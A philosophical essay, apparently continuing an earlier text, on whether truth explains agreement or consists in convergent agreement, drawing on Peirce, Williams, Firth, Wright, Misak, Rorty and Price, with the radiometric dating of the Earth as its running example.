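In 1956 the American geochemist Clair Patterson published an age for the Earth of about 4.55 billion years. Two kinds of uranium decay into different kinds of lead, and one kind of uranium decays much faster than the other. After 4.5 billion years, about half of the slower kind remains and only about 1 per cent of the faster kind. After 2 billion years, 73 per cent of the slower kind and 14 per cent of the faster kind would remain. The proportions of the two kinds of lead therefore depend on how long the uranium has been decaying. Patterson compared lead from meteorites, which formed at about the same time as the Earth, with lead from the sea floor. Later researchers got very similar ages for meteorites using other elements.

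The realist uses this agreement in an argument:

1. Geologists agree that the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old because it is about that old.
2. Nothing explains itself.
3. If the Earth's being that old were the same thing as geologists' agreeing that it is, step 1 would explain their agreement by itself.
4. So they are not the same thing.

This argument defeats the view that truth is whatever people now agree on. The convergence definition is harder to refute because it concerns what people *would* agree on, while step 1 explains what they *do* agree on. Truth defined this way could still explain actual agreement, just as a glass can break because it is fragile, even if being fragile only means that it would break if struck.

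Peirce gave a similar example in *Chapter IV. Of Reality*, a draft from 1872. A lead weight on a table is really heavy now, although to call it heavy means only that it would move towards the earth if nothing held it up. He wanted to extend this to everything that exists. On his view, the fact that a thing exists is the same as the fact that enough investigation would lead to a settled belief in it. The belief may come later or never, just as the weight may never fall.

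This answers step 3, but the realist can ask the same question again. Something about the glass, such as the way its atoms bond, explains why it would break. Why would inquirers settle on 4.5 billion years and not 2 billion? If they would do so because the Earth is that old, and its being that old just means that they would settle on that figure, the explanation is circular.

Peirce saw the difficulty and denied that there was anything further to explain. He found it strange that such varied observations lead everyone to one conclusion, but he thought that citing real things as their cause only restates "the strange fact in a more familiar way". He can still say that the decay of uranium explains the lead in meteorites, because inquirers would accept that too. He gives up only an explanation of why inquiry as a whole leads to one opinion. Realists also have to leave something unexplained,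 so this loss is smaller than it first appears.

But the Earth's age explains much besides what geologists think. For example, it explains the proportions of lead in a rock that nobody will ever collect, and what people would agree on does not seem to explain anything about that rock. If the age and the potential agreement were one fact under two descriptions, they should explain the same things. This is a good reason to think the realist is right that truth explains agreement, at least about the Earth.

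### A population deceived in the same way

In 1857 the English naturalist Philip Gosse proposed that God had created the world recently, complete with signs of a past that never happened, such as growth rings in the first trees. Somebody could make a planet this way, with exactly the lead that 4.5 billion years of radioactive decay would have left. Ten thousand years later, its geologists would finally agree that it is 4.5 billion years old, just as ours do about Earth, and no further evidence would change their minds. A realist can object that the maker's trick explains their agreement and the planet's age does not. On the convergence definition, their agreement makes it true that the planet is 4.5 billion years old.

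Putnam's argument about brains in vats is a reply to some cases of this kind. If all of humanity had always been in vats and shared one illusion, their word "tree" would refer to something in the illusion, and "There is a tree" might well be true. But the geologists on Gosse's planet have handled real rocks and lived through real years. When they say their planet is 4.5 billion years old, they mean what we would mean, and they are wrong by a factor of 450,000.

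Peirce's reply, in *How to Make Our Ideas Clear*, was that reality is independent of what you, I or any finite number of people think about it. That is a good answer to a deception that depends on controlling people, such as the one from George Orwell's *1984* that van Inwagen (2013) discusses in *Philosophy, politics, and objective truth*. The ruling Party claims to have invented the aeroplane, but Winston Smith remembers seeing aeroplanes before the Party took power. His interrogator, O'Brien, argues that the Party controls the past because it controls all records and all memories, a view he calls "collective solipsism". Van Inwagen answers that Winston's belief is true simply because there were aeroplanes before the Revolution. He thinks that anyone who denies this kind of objective truth has to explain how their position differs from O'Brien's.

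Peirce can distinguish his view from O'Brien's, because O'Brien identifies the past with what the Party has got people to believe, while Peirce identifies truth with an opinion that the Party cannot control. If, after the Party fell, somebody dug up an aeroplane older than the Party, its claim to have invented aeroplanes would be shown to be false. But this reply depends on evidence surviving, and the maker of Gosse's planet left no evidence of its true age.

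The 1872 draft contains a more ambitious argument, which would rule out undetectable deception. Peirce asks us to suppose that we all knew the full truth about everything. Our beliefs would then be identical, and they could not differ from reality, because any difference would be an error. He concludes that it is self-contradictory to contrast reality as it is with reality as people may know it. Realists accept that people who know everything are never wrong, but they deny that inquirers with all the evidence must know everything. The geologists on Gosse's planet have all the evidence and still do not know everything.

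### Science and ethics

The realist's argument depends on a fact that explains why people agree, and in some subjects it may be hard to find one. The English philosopher Bernard Williams contrasted science with ethics on this point in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). He thought we can hope that people will come to agree in science, and that the best explanation of their agreement will be that their answer represents how things are. He thought we cannot coherently hope for this about general ethical principles. People might still come to agree about ethics, perhaps because one way of life had spread across the world, but how things are would not explain their agreement.

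Williams thought science could aim at a description of the world that investigators with quite different senses and interests from ours could share. That description would also help explain how we come to have our more local views. For example, a scientist can explain why grass looks green to us and would look different to a creature with other eyes. Williams did not think ethics could explain its own success in any similar way. His contrast between science and ethics therefore does not rest on people disagreeing more about ethics than about physics.

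He made an exception for words such as "coward" and "brutality", which both describe and evaluate. People who use the word "coward" can agree that it applies to somebody because of what he did, so the facts guide their judgement. But this does not show that people who have no use for such words ought to adopt them.

Putnam rejected Williams's contrast between scientific and moral agreement. Williams's best explanation of scientific agreement mentions the content of people's beliefs and what they represent, and Putnam argued that a purely physical description of the world includes neither. He was probably right that physics alone cannot explain why geologists agree. Still, any explanation of their agreement will mention lead, whereas we can often explain why a whole society shares a moral code without assuming that the code is correct.

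### Agreement in reaction

If no moral facts explain moral agreement, perhaps the agreement itself settles what is right and wrong. The American philosopher Roderick Firth developed a theory of this kind, the ideal-observer theory, in 1952. It holds that to call an act wrong is to say that any ideal observer, if one existed, would react to it with a certain kind of disapproval. Such an observer knows all the non-moral facts, imagines them vividly, has no personal interests or emotions at stake, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being.

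Firth's observers *react* to the act, while the inquirers in the convergence definition *accept a claim*. Suppose we explain what wrongness is by saying that an act is wrong if and only if observers would believe that it is wrong. To understand this, we would need to know what the observers believe, which is that the act is wrong, and that is what we wanted explained. Firth has some hope of avoiding this circle because a feeling of disapproval can be described without using the word "wrong". The convergence definition faces the same circle on every subject if it is meant to explain what "p" says as well as what makes "p" true.

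Firth can also answer the question Socrates put to Euthyphro. An ideal observer, who starts with no facts about what is wrong, disapproves of torture because it hurts, and this disapproval makes torture wrong. The observer therefore has a reason for disapproving, unlike gods who love acts for no reason.

It follows that if normal human beings had enjoyed other people's pain, ideal observers might have approved of torture, and torture would have been right. A defender can refer to normal human beings as they actually are, but must then explain why their reactions deserve this authority. Richard Brandt objected in 1955 that ideal observers with different backgrounds might react differently to the same act. By Firth's definition, it would then not be true that the act is wrong, however strongly some of them disapproved.

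Defining truth by shared reactions works better for comedy. It is hard to believe that a joke could be hilarious if nobody who understood it would ever find it funny, whatever their mood. Whether a joke is funny may depend on how people react to it without depending on their opinions about what is funny. An audience could politely agree that a joke was funny when nobody had been amused. Peirce made a similar point about dreams in his 1878 essay. A dream depends on somebody's mind, because somebody had to dream it, but what the person dreamt does not depend on what anyone thinks the person dreamt.

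One of Wright's two tests for telling subjects like comedy from subjects like physics concerns disagreement. If two physicists disagree about the mass of a particle, and the question isn't vague, at least one of them must have made a mistake, had poor evidence or used a faulty instrument. Two people can disagree about a joke without any such fault.

The other test is whether the facts explain anything except through people's responses to them. The wetness of some rocks explains why people believe they are wet, but also why a walker slipped on them and why lichen grows there. The Earth's age passes easily, since it explains the lead in a rock that nobody has seen. A joke's being funny explains why people laugh and what happens as a result, but it doesn't seem to explain anything except through people's responses. Where a subject fails both tests, Wright thinks truth may be nothing more than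 lasting agreement under scrutiny. In physics, he thinks truth involves more, and agreement at best reflects it.

### One kind of truth or several

On Wright's view, truth differs by subject, a position called alethic pluralism. According to Misak (2026), in *Reclaiming Pluralism from the Truth Pluralist*, such pluralists typically take truth to be correspondence in science, coherence with axioms in mathematics, and superassertibility in ethics and comedy. She argues that this multiplies concepts and properties needlessly. She also thinks pluralists can never dispel the suspicion that only correspondence is real truth and that the other kinds are merely the best we can do where real truth is unavailable.

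Claims that combine subjects raise another difficulty. "The Earth is 4.5 billion years old and this joke is funny" can be true, but it is unclear which kind of truth it would have. A pluralist can say that the combined claim is true because each half is true in its own way. That seems acceptable for "and", but it leaves the pluralist with a general notion of truth that both halves share, and Misak thinks we should have started with that notion.

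Misak's view owes much to the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey. Ramsey held that there is one concept of truth and that each field has to work out for itself what is true. He treated a belief as a habit of action. Someone who believes in hell avoids whatever would send him there, which Ramsey noted is useful only if hell exists. If it doesn't, he misses a good deal of enjoyment for nothing. The example follows the realist's order of explanation, because whether the habit is useful depends on what exists.

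The English philosopher David Wiggins, whom Misak follows, includes this order of explanation in his account of truth. He lists several "marks" of truth, features that every true belief has, but does not offer them as a definition. One mark is that a true belief will command agreement in favourable circumstances, and that the best explanation of this agreement will depend on the belief being true. He contrasts this with a "chorus of agreement". The eight members of the history society who dated the bridge to 1790 were a chorus, because their agreement came from the guidebook and not from the bridge's real date. Misak applies the same test to people who believe that the Earth is flat. Conspiracy theories and politics explain their belief, while a great variety of evidence explains the belief that it is round.

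This removes most of the conflict with the realist, but only because Misak describes truth as belief that no further inquiry would overturn, and does not offer this as a definition. If it were a definition, "We agree because it is true" would mean only that we agree because no further inquiry would change our minds, and it would not explain why inquiry wouldn't.

Misak also applies the test to ethics, where she disagrees with Williams. She believes that the police officer Derek Chauvin acted in a cruel, racist and reprehensible way when he killed George Floyd by kneeling on his neck, and she thinks the best explanation of her belief is that he did act that way. Gilbert Harman had questioned such explanations in 1977. If you see children set fire to a cat, he argued, we can explain why you think it wrong by your upbringing and the cat's suffering, without assuming that it *is* wrong. Misak's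 explanation is convincing for "cruel", which is close to the words Williams made an exception for. It is less clear that "reprehensible" adds anything to the explanation.

She does not expect every moral question to have an answer. If she has $1,000 to give away, there may be no truth about whether she should give it to Oxfam, the local food bank or Doctors Without Borders, but it may still be true that she should give it to one of these three and false that she should give it to a white supremacist organisation. It was very hard to accept that a tray held fewer than twenty cakes but no particular number of them. The charity case is easier to accept because several options can be equally right.

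### What truth is for

Rorty thought it was a waste of time to argue about whether agreement makes a claim true or truth explains the agreement. Knowles (2026), in *Pragmatism, Truth, and Naturalism*, traces his view to the rejection of representationalism, the idea that the mind or language mirrors reality. Rorty argued that once we give up this idea, we have no use for truth in either role. We use the word "true" to endorse a claim, and also to warn that a justified belief may not be true, which means only that a better-informed audience might reject it. He therefore held that aiming at truth adds nothing to justifying our beliefs to others.

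Misak recalls that in 2000 Rorty conceded to the philosopher Bjørn Ramberg that it had been a mistake to move from criticising the idea of truth as accurate representation to denying that true statements get things right. Rorty could then agree that geologists got the Earth's age right, but he still rejected philosophical theories of what getting it right consists in.

Habermas objected that Rorty could not explain why people argue as they do. If we replace truth with what counts as justified for us, he said, we lose a speaker's reason to seek agreement (quoted in Voparil 2026). Rorty could answer that people happen to want larger audiences, and some do. But Ruth, who found the 1823 contract in the archive, would think the other villagers were wrong about the bridge even if she had no wish to persuade anyone.

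The Australian philosopher Huw Price turned this into a detailed argument in "Truth as Convenient Friction" (2003). He imagines a community that criticises assertions only when the speaker doesn't believe them or lacks adequate grounds by the speaker's own standards. Suppose Ruth tells a neighbour that the bridge dates from 1823, and he says 1790. Both are sincere, and each has grounds. Neither has broken the community's rules, so they can shrug and move on, like two people who order different dishes in a restaurant.

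According to Price, we have a third rule, which makes it a mistake to say that the bridge was built in 1790 if it was not, however sincere and well grounded the speaker is. This rule makes disagreement matter, because when two people contradict each other, at least one of them must be breaking it. The resulting friction gives people a reason to argue and sometimes to improve their opinions. Price takes this to refute Rorty's claim that a norm of truth makes no difference to what we do.

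Rorty replied by appealing to Davidson. Price (2026), looking back on the exchange, argues that the appeal backfires. He also compares his method with Edward Craig's, which explains the concept of knowledge by starting from people who lack it and asking what need would lead them to it. Price offers this kind of explanation for truth itself. Williams admired Craig's method but declined to attempt such an explanation of truth.

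If Price is right, the convergence definition also gets the order of truth and agreement backwards. People would not keep arguing until they agreed unless they already thought disagreement was a sign of error. They need the norm of truth before they can reach a final opinion, so the norm cannot come from that opinion.

*The Price of Truth* reports that Price regards truth, conceived as a property for philosophers to analyse, as something like a metaphysical myth. The paper accepts that norms are an essential part of what truth does for us, but disagrees with him about the myth. That disagreement is reasonable because, under the third rule, Ruth's neighbour is mistaken if the bridge was not built in 1790. Anyone who follows the rule therefore treats the facts about the bridge, rather than what he and Ruth might eventually agree on, as settling the matter.

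In 2025 the philosopher Shamik Dasgupta argued for shifting the question from truth to our practices. For geology, that would mean asking why we should let lead in meteorites settle our opinions about the Earth's age when other methods, such as the method of authority that Peirce described, would be easier. This is a better question than what truth consists in, since the answer could affect how people inquire. But it is hard to answer without saying that the lead, unlike an authority's decree, depends on how old the Earth is, which is the realist's explanation of why geologists agree.
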